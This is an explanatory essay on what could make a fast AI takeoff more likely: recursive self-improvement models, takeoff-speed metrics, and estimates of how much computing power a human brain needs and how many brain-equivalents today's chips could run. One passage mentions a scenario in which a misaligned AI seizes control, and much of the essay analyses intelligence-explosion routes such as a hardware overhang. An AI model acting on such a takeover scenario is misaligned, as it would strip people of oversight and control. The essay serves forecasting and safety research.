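# Conditions that would make a fast AI takeoff more likely: brain-equivalent compute, chip supply, hardware progress and decentralised training

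## What a fast takeoff is and how computing power bears on it

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level usefulness to far beyond it, which might take months or decades. In a fast takeoff, AI makes as much progress in one year as people are used to seeing in several. Researchers disagree about how likely this is. A faster takeoff would leave less time to notice warning signs and to do safety work on systems that resemble the dangerous ones. It would also leave rivals less time to catch up with whoever is ahead.

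Companies need computing power both to train AI models, which takes a very large number of arithmetic operations on specialised chips, and to run the finished models. More chips, faster chips and more efficient software all tend to produce more capable AI. Whether any of them would also make the takeoff faster is a separate question.

### From Good's argument to "foom"

The mathematician I. J. Good set out the basic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better one, which could do the same again, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". When the economist Tom Cunningham collected the vocabulary of more than two dozen publications for *Definitions of Recursive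 Self-Improvement* (2026), he found that most of the terms had not been reused after they were coined, but "intelligence explosion" was one of the few in common use.

Good's word "unquestionably" is open to doubt. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that AI could take over all of AI research without setting off an explosion. If each generation of AI is 10% better at research than the last, but the next improvement is 20% harder to find, progress slows even with no human in the process. Self-improvement can also stall for lack of something that intelligence doesn't supply, such as chips to run experiments on. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, doubts the earlier step of AI becoming able to take over the research. Recent models have improved most at tasks whose answers a computer can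 check automatically, especially coding. This doesn't show that they are improving at the other things AI research needs, such as dropping an approach that has failed.

The term "foom" came later, and the economist Robin Hanson used it in November 2008 in the title of a blog post, *AI Go Foom*, which tried to summarise the views of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky used it himself that December in a post called *Hard Takeoff*, where he compared ordinary research to a bond whose owner spends the interest, and self-improving AI to a bond whose owner uses the interest to buy more bonds. He argued that self-improvement of this kind should either peter out quickly or "go FOOM", because only a very exact law of diminishing returns would keep it at a pace humans could follow. Hanson expected a gradual change like the agricultural and industrial revolutions, according to the blog post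 *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Their exchange later became a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

One reader of *Hard Takeoff* objected that Yudkowsky's equation for reinvested returns, dy/dt = m·y, works for any value of m, so it doesn't distinguish a fast regime from a slow one. That seems right, at least about the equation. Calling a takeoff fast requires a numerical rate and something to compare it with.

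### Capability and economic impact

Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) distinguishes a takeoff in capabilities (how quickly AI systems improve as they approach and pass human intelligence) from a takeoff in impact (how quickly their effect on the world goes from significant to transformative). For the economy, he takes "significant" to mean adding about $5 trillion a year to world output, and "transformative" to mean roughly a tenfold rise in the growth rate.

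A jump in AI capability makes a jump in impact more likely, but the two can rise at different speeds. Regulation and safety concerns could keep very capable AI out of most workplaces for decades. Or businesses might adopt advanced systems faster than they adopted crude ones, and impact would then rise more steeply than capability. In Davidson's extreme case, rules prevent AI from having almost any economic effect until a misaligned system seizes control.

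The best-known measure of impact comes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year, and fast otherwise. Either kind would be a sharp break from past growth. Davidson's historical table shows world output doubling about every 19 years as of 2019, and the doubling time did not fall by half in any of the five doublings since 1913.

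Economic output is a poor early warning, though, because the economic signs of a dangerous capability may appear long after the capability does. Output can also change little when capability jumps. In Davidson's growth model, unlimited cognitive labour raises world output only about fourfold if technology and the stock of physical capital stay fixed, because thinking can't replace physical things such as building materials. From here on, "takeoff" means a takeoff in capability.

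### Three years in one, and ten years in one

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Tom Houlden, offers a workable measure of takeoff speed, which is how many years of AI progress, at recent rates, fit into one calendar year. It singles out two thresholds, three years and ten. A fast takeoff means three or more years of progress at the 2024–25 pace within one year, and foom means ten or more.

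Davidson and Houlden put the chances of the two at about 60% and 20%, assuming that a company already has AI able to replace all its human researchers, that no human step holds up the work, and that the company's stock of computing power stays constant. The overall chance of a fast takeoff also depends on how likely those conditions are.

About three years separated GPT-2, a 2019 model that wrote passable paragraphs, from GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. Another three separated GPT-3.5 from o3, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering. A fast takeoff would bring a similar jump in one year, starting from systems much stronger than o3.

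The Epoch Capabilities Index is a finer measure, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single score. Epoch AI, the research organisation that produces it, estimates that the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since 2024. At that rate, three years of progress in one year would be a rise of 45 points, and ten years of progress in one would be a rise of 150. A rise of 45 points a year is about 11 points a quarter, compared with fewer than 4 on the current trend. One strong release could produce an 11-point quarter by chance, so it would take several in a row to provide much evidence of a speed-up. The 150-point figure is more hypothetical, because the index is built from existing tests, which may run out of hard questions well before scores rise that far.

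### The units of computing power

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on two numbers, such as a multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. Nvidia's H100, the usual unit for counting AI hardware, performs about 10^15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, or nearly 10^20 FLOP in a day.

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Davidson and Houlden use 10^28 FLOP as their example for an AI that could automate AI research. A million H100s running at full speed would take about 116 days to perform that many operations. In practice it would take longer, because no real training run keeps its chips fully busy.

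Inference compute is the computing power needed to run a trained model, measured here as a rate. Davidson's 2023 report uses 10^15 FLOP/s as a standard middle estimate for the human brain. An A100, the chip before the H100, delivered about 10^14 FLOP/s and rented for $1 an hour, so matching the brain's rate cost about $10 an hour. If an AI with human abilities needed only that much compute and had been trained on a million H100s, those chips could run a million copies of it as soon as training ended. The result depends heavily on how much compute the AI would need, but the possibility explains why people who worry about fast takeoff pay attention to the chips that already exist.

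Effective compute multiplies the physical quantity by the gain from better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues give a gain of 700 between 2019 and 2026 for one fixed goal, matching GPT-2 at predicting text. That is about 2.5-fold a year. (They add that a fuller account would look at useful abilities too, and at whether the gains depend on scale.) A developer whose algorithms improved at that pace, and who quadrupled its training compute over the same twelve months, would end the year with ten times the effective compute. Tenfold a year is also Forethought's rough figure for the recent trend, and it allows both events to be put in the same terms:

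| | Years of progress in one year | Rise on the Epoch index | Growth in effective compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recent trend | 1 | 15 points | 10-fold |
| Fast takeoff | 3 | 45 points | 1,000-fold |
| Foom | 10 | 150 points | 10-billion-fold |

The index rises by equal steps while effective compute multiplies. Both can be true because the shape of a trend depends on the scale used to measure it. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings have risen roughly in a straight line. An Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of playing strength, which has grown exponentially for the same programs. Measuring progress in years avoids having to choose a scale, but it requires assuming that the old trend would have continued, because nobody knows what a normal 2030 model looks like.

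### Three ways it could happen

The first is a new kind of AI that gets much more out of each operation than present models do. If the chips already installed are more than enough to run it, there is a hardware overhang, and the new software can spread across those chips about as fast as its owners can copy it. In 2008, Yudkowsky wrote that hardware was so far ahead of AI theory that getting the theory right could produce a "huge, discontinuous jolt". The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes expects something similar. Davidson and Houlden leave such a change of paradigm out of their model, but they think it is the more likely way to get as much as thirty years of progress in one year.

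Software could also improve on fixed hardware without any such break. AI systems would do the research, their discoveries would let the same chips run more or better AI researchers, and those would make further discoveries. This is usually called a software intelligence explosion, and economists' models differ on whether it would speed up or die out. With the chips held constant, a fast takeoff needs a 1,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency in one year, whereas the earlier 700-fold gain took seven years. This comparison somewhat overstates the difficulty, because the 700-fold figure leaves out improvements from fine-tuning and from better use of a finished model, both of which Forethought counts as software. Forethought attributes half of recent progress to software, so achieving three years of total progress in one year through software alone would require six years' worth of software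 progress.

A third route is growth in the hardware itself. In a 1985 argument that Ord retells, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff supposed that chip speeds double every two years and that AI running on those chips takes over the research. After the first doubling the AI researchers work twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes six months, and the whole infinite series finishes within four years. In reality, chip research has needed more and more people and money, and a new generation of chips takes time to manufacture however quickly someone designs it. Simply building more chips doesn't look much more promising as a sole cause. If algorithms kept improving 2.5-fold a year, training compute would have to grow about 400-fold in a year to reach the 1,000-fold total. Faster hardware growth matters more as an addition to the other two routes, and in Davidson's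 compute-centric model, spending, chip research and software all reinforce one another.

### Earlier is not the same as faster

An advance in AI hardware can bring capable AI nearer without making the takeoff faster. Suppose that AI able to take over AI research needs 1,000 times today's effective compute, and that effective compute grows tenfold a year. The threshold is then three years away. If engineers find a way to pool chips at many distant sites into a single training run, and this immediately makes the largest possible run ten times bigger, the threshold is only two years away. But effective compute still grows tenfold a year after that one-time gain, so it crosses the threshold at the same speed as before. The advance therefore gives no new reason to expect a fast takeoff.

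The *Takeoff speeds report* notes that, for a given training requirement, AGI (AI that can do virtually every cognitive task a person can) arrives later if takeoff is faster. This is because, in a fast takeoff, the systems before AGI did little to speed up its development. Very useful coding assistants today might therefore be evidence for an earlier and more gradual takeoff.

The other confusion is between the amount of computing power and its growth rate. Suppose the world now has 20 million H100-equivalents, twice as many as a year ago. If the stock also doubled in each of the two previous years, the latest doubling is already part of the 15-points-a-year trend, and the size of the total is not evidence of a faster pace. A higher growth rate, such as a change from doubling to quadrupling each year, would be evidence of one.

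Levels do matter on some routes. If a new and economical kind of AI arrived, and each copy needed one H100, a stock of 20 million chips would allow 20 million copies where a stock of 2 million would allow 2 million, so the level would set the height of the jump. For software improvement on fixed hardware the level matters less than one might think. In Davidson and Houlden's equations, the ratio between one doubling time of software and the next depends on how fast ideas get harder to find and on how much extra research labour helps. The quantity of compute doesn't appear in that ratio at all. More chips would shorten every doubling, but whether each doubling is shorter than the last would be unaffected. (This result depends on their assumption about how well labour can stand in for compute, which other researchers dispute.)

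### Exponential growth, faster growth, and growth to infinity

Ord separates three kinds of growth, starting from equations that relate an AI's capability A to the rate at which A rises. He distinguishes "exponential" from "explosive" growth, though people often use the terms interchangeably.

If the rate is proportional to the level, dA/dt = kA, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. Economists often generalise this to dA/dt = kA^r. When r is above 1, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time of the one before, as in Solomonoff's series of two years, one year, six months. The times add up to a finite total, so the curve reaches infinity on a definite date. Ord calls this singular growth. (Forethought uses the letter r for a different quantity, the returns to software research, though there too progress accelerates when r is above 1.)

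Growth can also fall between these cases, getting faster forever without ever reaching infinity. Ord's example is dA/dt = A·log(A), for which successive doublings take roughly 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a unit of time. The sum of these times grows without limit, so A is finite at every date. Models of the form kA^r can't represent this case, because in them any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in finite time. Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for growth to infinity in finite time, and use "self-sustaining acceleration" when the growth rate rises with no increase in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute.

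Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects a real infinity, but he considers what it would take to get close. He thinks this depends on the generation time, the time it takes to go once round the feedback loop. In each step of the loop, developers train a model, the model helps to design its successor, and they train that. If every step takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many fit before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so total progress by that date is finite, however large the steps. Singular growth requires step times that shrink towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many steps to fit into a finite period, which Ord thinks is very unlikely. A successor to the lithography that prints today's most advanced chips might take decades, and better pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) takes months. An AI can rewrite its own scaffold, the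 program that wraps around a model and directs it, in seconds. But the scaffold is only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so Ord expects the gains from rewriting it to run out soon.

Generation time matters just as much for the two finite events. If one turn of the loop takes six months, only two fit in a year, and a fast takeoff requires each to deliver eighteen months of normal progress, or about a 32-fold gain in effective compute. Foom would require a 100,000-fold gain per turn. If a turn takes one month, twelve fit in a year, and the required gain per turn falls to about 1.8-fold for a fast takeoff and 7-fold for foom. One more round of tuning could plausibly produce a 1.8-fold gain, but probably not a tenfold one.

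Neither event requires the curve to change shape. Ord's final example is AI that makes research run ten times as fast and has no further effect. That gives a decade of progress every year, which is foom by the definition above, and the growth could be purely exponential throughout. Conversely, a growth rate might rise year after year from a low base without ever reaching three years of progress in one year. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the related point that rapid growth in capability is neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a self-amplifying loop is at work, and that the feedback delay determines how soon such a loop becomes visible.

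Ord also doubts that singular growth can be detected from a short stretch of data, because a stronger return at a later stage can make up for a weak one earlier. He suggests watching how the returns change and how far the generation time can fall, rather than relying on a single decisive test. He thinks governments might reasonably require the leading AI companies to report their generation times, particularly for pretraining and the later stage of training in which a model practises on problems with checkable answers.

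## Estimating the computing power that matches a human brain

Researchers who need a figure for the computing power of a human brain often use 10^15 FLOP/s, from Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote it for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) after consulting more than thirty experts, and also published a shorter account, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020). He asked how many FLOP/s would be enough, with the right software, to do any cognitive task a brain can do. His examples include writing code within an hour to solve a complex problem described in English, and reviewing a paper submitted to *Nature* within a week.

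The size of any hardware overhang depends on how much computing power it takes to match a human brain. If that figure is ten times lower, existing chips could run ten times as many copies of an AI that uses computation as efficiently as the brain. Carlsmith used four methods to estimate it, and their results differ by many orders of magnitude, so it helps to know which assumptions cause the differences.

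### Counting spikes

Carlsmith puts most weight on what he calls the mechanistic method, which adds up the cost of modelling the brain's parts in just enough detail to reproduce what they do. The brain has about 100 billion neurons. Each sends out brief electrical pulses, or spikes, which travel along a fibre to its junctions with other neurons, the synapses. A spike that arrives at a synapse makes the receiving neuron slightly more or less likely to fire in its turn. The cost of modelling this traffic is a product of three numbers:

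FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per second at each synapse × FLOP per spike

A neuron has between 1,000 and 10,000 synapses on average, which gives 10^14 to 10^15 synapses in the whole brain. The count is uncertain because synapses are visible only under an electron microscope and start to decay soon after death.

The average firing rate is harder to estimate. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, and several older estimates assumed averages of 10 or 100. Carlsmith uses 0.1 to 1, mainly because spikes use energy. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that the cortex has enough energy for an average of about 0.16 spikes per second per neuron, and that a rate of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Recordings may also overstate the average, because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells.

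The simplest model uses one operation per spike, which adds a number for the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's voltage. Carlsmith's upper figure is 100 operations per spike, which allows for complications such as the way a synapse's effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar budgeted 40 FLOP for that rise and fade.

Multiplying the low ends of the ranges gives 10^13 FLOP/s, and multiplying the high ends gives 10^17 FLOP/s. A central estimate uses the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale: 3 × 10^14 synapses, 0.3 spikes per second and 10 FLOP per spike. The product is 9 × 10^14, or roughly 10^15 FLOP/s. If neurons instead fired ten times a second on average, the central estimate would be 3 × 10^16 FLOP/s.

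A model also has to work out whether each neuron fires. Since synapses outnumber neurons by a factor of thousands, one might expect this to cost almost nothing. But in the calculation above a synapse costs something only when a spike arrives, whereas a typical simulation updates every neuron a thousand times a second or more. The total therefore depends on how detailed the model of a neuron has to be:

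| Model of one neuron | Cost per neuron | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple threshold unit, as in artificial neural networks | 1 FLOP every 10 ms | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich model, two equations that reproduce many firing patterns | 13 FLOP every ms | 10^15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks the flow of ions through the cell's membrane | 120 FLOP every 0.1 ms | 10^17 |
| Deep network trained to imitate a detailed model of a cortical neuron | 10^7 FLOP every ms | 10^21 |

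Carlsmith thinks that running a Hodgkin–Huxley model for every neuron is more than task performance requires, so he goes no higher than 10^17 here too. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) give similar estimates in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, with 4 to 40 FLOP per millisecond for the simplest spiking models and from a few hundred to well over a thousand for Hodgkin–Huxley. They add that the Izhikevich model can need hundreds or thousands of FLOP per millisecond at high accuracy, which would raise its figure in the table to between 10^16 and a few times 10^17.

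The brain has other ways of passing signals, including chemicals that diffuse through the tissue and cells that aren't neurons. Carlsmith expects these to add little to the computing power needed, because each is slower, less precisely targeted, less common or less clearly relevant to performing tasks than spikes.

### Scaling up from vision

The functional method is to take a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, measure how much computing power the computer needs, and scale that up to the whole brain. The robotics researcher Hans Moravec applied it to the retina, the thin layer of neural tissue at the back of the eye. He assumed that the retina's job is to detect edges and motion, which takes about 10^9 calculations per second, and scaled this up to 10^14 for the whole brain.

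Later researchers trained neural networks to predict how the retina's output neurons fire when an animal sees natural images. About a million of these neurons send their fibres down the optic nerve. Carlsmith's very uncertain estimate is that running such networks for that many cells would take 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s. This is 10,000 to 100,000 times Moravec's figure for the retina.

Part of the gap exists because Moravec left out some of what the retina does, such as anticipating motion, signalling that an expected stimulus is absent, and adapting to different lighting. Another part is probably that the networks use more computation than they need. Their designers wanted accurate predictions, and nobody has shown that a much smaller network couldn't make them. Moravec's figure is therefore likely to be too low and the neural-network figure may well be too high, but it isn't clear by how much.

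Scaling up from the retina to the whole brain adds more uncertainty, because the brain is 10^3 to 10^6 times the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. Moravec's retina estimate gives 10^12 to 10^15 calculations per second for the brain, and the estimates based on neural networks give 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s. The retina may also be a poor sample, because it is more specialised than most of the brain and changes less with experience.

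Estimates based on the visual cortex, which processes signals from the retina, are lower. EfficientNet-B2, a neural network that sorts images into 1,000 categories, uses about 10^9 FLOP per image. People recognise about ten images a second, so matching that rate requires about 10^10 FLOP/s. Carlsmith assumes that recognising images as well as humans do would take 100 times as much, or 10^12 FLOP/s. He also assumes that the task uses 1% of the visual cortex, or 0.01% to 0.1% of the whole brain. Dividing 10^12 FLOP/s by that share of the brain gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Other assumptions give results from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

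He calls these inputs "very made-up", and the share of the cortex used to recognise an image is poorly defined. The calculation is still somewhat useful as a check. An estimate far above 10^17 FLOP/s would require assuming that EfficientNet-B2 does about a thousandth of what 1% of the primary visual cortex does, which seems low for a network that classifies images about as accurately as people do.

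### Limits from energy and communication

The limit method uses physics to look for an upper bound on the computing power needed. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, which is enough for at most 7 × 10^21 erasures a second.

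Ordinary computer arithmetic erases bits, which requires a minimum amount of energy. An ideal computer using as much power as the brain could perform 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s if each operation erased one bit, about 10^21 if each erased eight, and about 10^19 if it multiplied numbers the way current chips do. These figures aren't strict upper limits on the computing power needed to match the brain, because the brain may not work through operations of this kind. In theory, a computer can carry out arbitrarily complicated calculations while erasing very few bits.

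Carlsmith nevertheless thinks the requirement is unlikely to exceed these limits, and several of the experts he consulted were confident that it is far below them. One reason is that biological tissue uses far more energy than the physical minimum. He cites a 1998 estimate that synapses and cells use 10^5 to 10^8 times as much. If every erasure used that much energy, 20 watts would allow only about 10^14 to 10^17 erasures a second, which is close to the range estimated by counting spikes. The agreement is loose because nobody knows how many erasures correspond to one useful FLOP.

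The communication method, which Carlsmith covers only briefly, compares how fast brains and computers move information. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* uses traversed edges per second (TEPS), a benchmark that measures how many links between points a computer follows each second as it searches a large random network. AI Impacts counts each spike that crosses a synapse as one link followed, and puts the brain at between 1.8 × 10^13 and 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS. The eight supercomputers it examined had roughly 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each TEPS. At the same ratio, the brain would have about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

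This estimate is in effect the spike count with 500 or 600 FLOP per spike instead of 1 to 100. It assumes that brains balance arithmetic and communication as supercomputers do, which AI Impacts has not investigated. Paul Christiano made a looser comparison with a V100, an Nvidia chip that performs up to about 10^14 FLOP/s. He thought the chip could move information at least as well as the brain, which would suggest that 10^14 FLOP/s or less is enough to match the brain.

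### Matching a brain and emulating one

Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does, and that the chance of needing more than 10^21 FLOP/s is below 10%. He found the arguments for needing less than 10^13 FLOP/s more convincing than those for needing more than 10^17, but stressed that neuroscientists have no consensus on the matter.

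Much larger numbers are also in circulation. In *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated what it would take to emulate a brain at various levels of detail. AI Impacts lists the three levels that participants in their workshop considered most plausible. A network of spiking neurons needs 10^18 FLOP/s, a model that adds the electrical behaviour of each cell needs 10^22, and one that adds the cell's chemistry needs 10^25. For the random behaviour of single molecules, their figure was 10^43. (As Carlsmith notes, people who attend a workshop on brain emulation are not a random sample of experts.)

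An emulation has to meet a stricter standard than an AI that matches a person's performance. Zanichelli and colleagues define an emulation as a model that produces the same outputs as the original through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. An AI that matches a person's performance only has to produce outputs as good as the person's, by any means. For example, modelling the current through each transistor in a pocket calculator would take vastly more arithmetic than the calculator itself performs, and would be unnecessary for someone who wanted only the sums.

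The figure of 10^18 for spiking neurons is a thousand times Carlsmith's 10^15, though both describe neurons that send spikes to one another. Most of the gap comes from what each estimate counts. Sandberg and Bostrom update each of 10^15 synapses every millisecond, whether or not a spike has arrived, which already makes 10^18 updates a second. Carlsmith counts only the spikes, of which there are at most 10^15 a second. He also points out that the roadmap's method, with 10 FLOP per update, should have given 10^19.

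Some more recent estimates differ for the same kind of reason. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) puts the human brain between 8.6 × 10^16 and 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s. That range is what 86 billion neurons would use if each fired 1,000 to 2,000 times a second, the physical maximum, at 1,000 to 10,000 FLOP per firing. At one spike per second, the same calculation gives about 10^14 to 10^15. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10^16 as a reference value and reports a range of 10^15 to 10^17 in the literature, while *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) still uses Carlsmith's 10^15. None of these gives much reason to move the central estimate by more than a factor of ten.

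### Learning and memory

The brain changes as it works and can learn new tasks, so the estimate has to include the computation needed for learning. How the brain learns is unknown, but known learning methods give some idea of how much computation this takes. Gradient descent, the standard way of training artificial networks, roughly doubles the computation needed to run one. Simple rules that strengthen a synapse when the neurons on both sides of it are active take perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. More elaborate models, in which each synapse keeps several variables that change at different speeds, might multiply the computation needed by 2 to 30.

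Two other observations suggest that learning adds only modestly to the computation required. Many of the changes involved in learning are slow: in adult mice, only 3% to 5% of the small spines that carry synapses appeared or disappeared over two weeks. Lennie also estimates that more than half of the cortex's energy goes to ordinary signalling, which leaves less than half for learning and everything else. Carlsmith takes this as a hint that learning might add less than a factor of two. The inference is weak, because energy use need not be proportional to the amount of computation. But even a factor of 30 would raise the central case only to about 3 × 10^16, which is still within his range.

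This is the compute needed for learning in a system that already works like a brain. It doesn't include training an AI from scratch, which usually takes much more. Estimates of training compute, some of which are based on the computation a brain performs over a lifetime, need their own assumptions.

Memory and bandwidth are a more practical problem. Carlsmith assumes that a computer has enough of both to keep its arithmetic units busy. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, these are now the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating mammalian brains, ahead of raw processing power. In an early simulation of a whole brain, the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store all the synaptic strengths, so his program regenerated the brain's anatomy at every time step.

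The claim that one chip equals one brain covers only arithmetic, not memory. A 2015 study found that each synapse stores at least 4.7 bits, so by a rough estimate the 3 × 10^14 synapses of the central case hold about 180 terabytes. An H100 performs 10^15 FLOP/s but has only 80 gigabytes of fast memory. A model that copied every synapse would therefore fill the memory of more than 2,000 H100s, although one could do the arithmetic. An AI that stores its knowledge in some other way might need far less memory.

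### How efficient the brain is

At best, all four methods show that some amount of computing power is enough to match the brain. Carlsmith compares the problem to wondering whether you have enough bricks for a bridge. If the only bridge you know of contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 will do, but a better design might use far fewer. AI might likewise match the brain with much less than 10^15 FLOP/s. A fast takeoff might require even less, because AI that speeds up AI research doesn't have to do everything else that people can do.

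How much lower depends partly on how efficient the brain is, which is disputed. The brain had to evolve from slow and noisy parts, fit inside a skull, run on 20 watts and be encoded in a genome, with no chance to start again from a new design. Many neurons also seem to duplicate one another's work. Carlsmith takes these as reasons to expect that software could be more efficient.

*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, instead raises Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s by one to two orders of magnitude, on the grounds that the brain is "known to be highly efficient". The result is 10^24 FLOP per year for the hardest tasks, or about 3 × 10^16 FLOP/s, with two orders of magnitude of uncertainty in either direction.

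The brain is energy-efficient, but that has no direct bearing on how many operations an AI would need. GATE's adjustment makes sense only if the brain also gets more out of each operation than AI software will. There is some evidence for this in learning, since people seem to need far less practice than AI systems to pick up a new skill. The evidence is thinner for running a finished system, and the networks that classify images at 10^10 FLOP/s count somewhat against the idea. Christiano suggested that the brain's computing budget might be close to the minimum needed. People can do so many different things that he expected the brain to use most of its resources and a nearly optimal method for at least some of them.

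Even with the theoretical minimum of computing power, engineers would still have to find software that can match the brain with it. A computer running at 10^15 FLOP/s might be more than enough for some possible program, while the programs that current training methods produce might need a thousand times more. Carlsmith's estimate doesn't cover how hard it would be to find the more efficient program.

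### What a single neuron can do

Carlsmith thinks the largest source of uncertainty about the computing power needed to model whether neurons fire is the dendrites, the branching extensions on which a neuron receives most of its inputs. Dendrites can produce spikes of their own, which simple models leave out by representing them as wires that carry signals to the cell body. In one set of recordings from living animals, there were five to ten times as many spikes in the dendrites as in the cell bodies.

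Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, gave Carlsmith a reason to think that dendritic computation adds little to the compute required. For example, a simple neuron might sum 1,000 inputs at one FLOP each, then apply a nonlinear function that takes 10 FLOP, for a total of 1,010. If the neuron had ten dendritic branches, each of which summed 100 inputs and applied its own nonlinear function before the cell body combined the results, the total would rise only to 1,120. Because dendrites branch like a tree, there can't be more branches than inputs, so the total can grow by a factor of 11 at most.

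The argument is weaker if a model has to recompute every branch each millisecond, since most synapses receive no spike in that time. With 100 branches per neuron, computing the curves alone would then take about 10^17 FLOP/s for the whole brain. That is a hundred times the central case, though still only at the top of Carlsmith's range. Several of the experts he consulted thought a handful of branches per neuron would be enough.

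The main evidence for a far higher figure comes from David Beniaguev and colleagues, who in 2020 trained artificial networks to imitate a detailed computer model of one cortical neuron. They needed seven layers with 128 channels each. When they removed the effects of NMDA receptors, which respond strongly when many nearby inputs arrive together, a single hidden layer was enough. The seven-layer network requires about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron, or 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s for the brain. *Quantum error correction and biological error correction* (2026) gives the number of hidden layers as five. If the layers are equally wide, that would hardly change the total, because most of the arithmetic is in the first layer, which takes input from more than a thousand synapses.

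There are good reasons not to take 10^21 at face value. Beniaguev's group thought that a smaller network could probably do the same job. They also required their network to predict both voltage and spike timing very precisely, and the brain's performance may not depend on that precision. And a system that takes a lot of computation to predict isn't necessarily doing that much computation itself. As Carlsmith says, predicting a hurricane may take a supercomputer, but the hurricane can't do the supercomputer's other work.

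In a recent analysis of recorded mouse neurons, the simultaneous activity of relatively few other cells accounted for more than 90% of the uncertainty about whether a given neuron was firing. How simple a neuron looks depends on which signals are observed, so this result doesn't show that neurons are simple. *How Long Is the Coast of a Neuron?* (Dehghani, 2026) illustrates this with an imaginary neuron that has three inputs on each of two branches. It fires with a probability of 6%, plus 40 percentage points for each branch on which all three inputs are active at once. A model that only adds up the separate effects of the six inputs captures 55% of the information they carry about firing. If an observer of the same neuron sees just one combined signal at the cell body, a similar model captures about 99% of the information that remains.

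This matters less for estimating FLOP/s than it might for neuroscience, because a model that predicts a neuron's output well enough will serve even if the neuron produces that output differently. The mouse result falls short of such a model, since some of the cells used for the prediction may be responding to the neuron rather than driving it. Computing the firing probability of Dehghani's neuron also takes only seven arithmetic operations, so a neuron can combine its inputs in complicated ways without using anything like 10^10 FLOP/s.

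Beniaguev's group proposed a more direct test: teaching a real cortical neuron a task that normally takes a large network, such as recognising handwritten digits. Christiano was very sceptical that a neuron could learn this. Success would probably change the estimate more than any other single finding. If ordinary cortical neurons do useful work on that scale, the requirement for software that works the way the brain does could rise from 10^15 FLOP/s towards 10^21, and a given stock of chips would run up to a million times fewer copies. A low-compute model that accurately predicted neurons in a living animal, across the inputs they normally receive, would have a smaller effect, making the highest estimates much less plausible but barely changing the central one.

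## Comparing brain estimates with the hardware that exists

The AI chips now installed could run millions of copies of software as efficient as the brain if each copy needs 10^15 FLOP/s, the central estimate, but only a few dozen if each needs 10^21, the highest estimate. A sudden jump on existing hardware is therefore quite possible at the central estimate and close to impossible at the highest.

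### How many brains the world's chips could run

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If a chip takes three months to install, about 16 million of these were running. At 10^15 FLOP/s each, their total capacity was 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP/s.

According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, total computing capacity rose 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the total sold would rise from about 12 million H100-equivalents by mid-2025 to about 31 million by mid-2026.

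These totals describe the chips' maximum speed on paper, but real chips spend some of their time idle or waiting for data. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that chips serving AI models to users work at 40% to 70% of capacity, and that China's whole fleet, including chips in transit or in reserve, works at 10% to 30%. Both ranges are based partly on conversations with people in the field. The whole-fleet rate reflects what the chips are worth to their owners today. Much more valuable AI would give the owners a reason to use them more, so the last column below assumes 40%.

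| FLOP/s needed per brain | 16 million H100-equivalents at full speed | 31 million at full speed | 31 million at 40% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^13 | 1.6 billion | 3.1 billion | 1.2 billion |
| 10^15 | 16 million | 31 million | 12 million |
| 10^17 | 160,000 | 310,000 | 120,000 |
| 10^21 | 16 | 31 | 12 |

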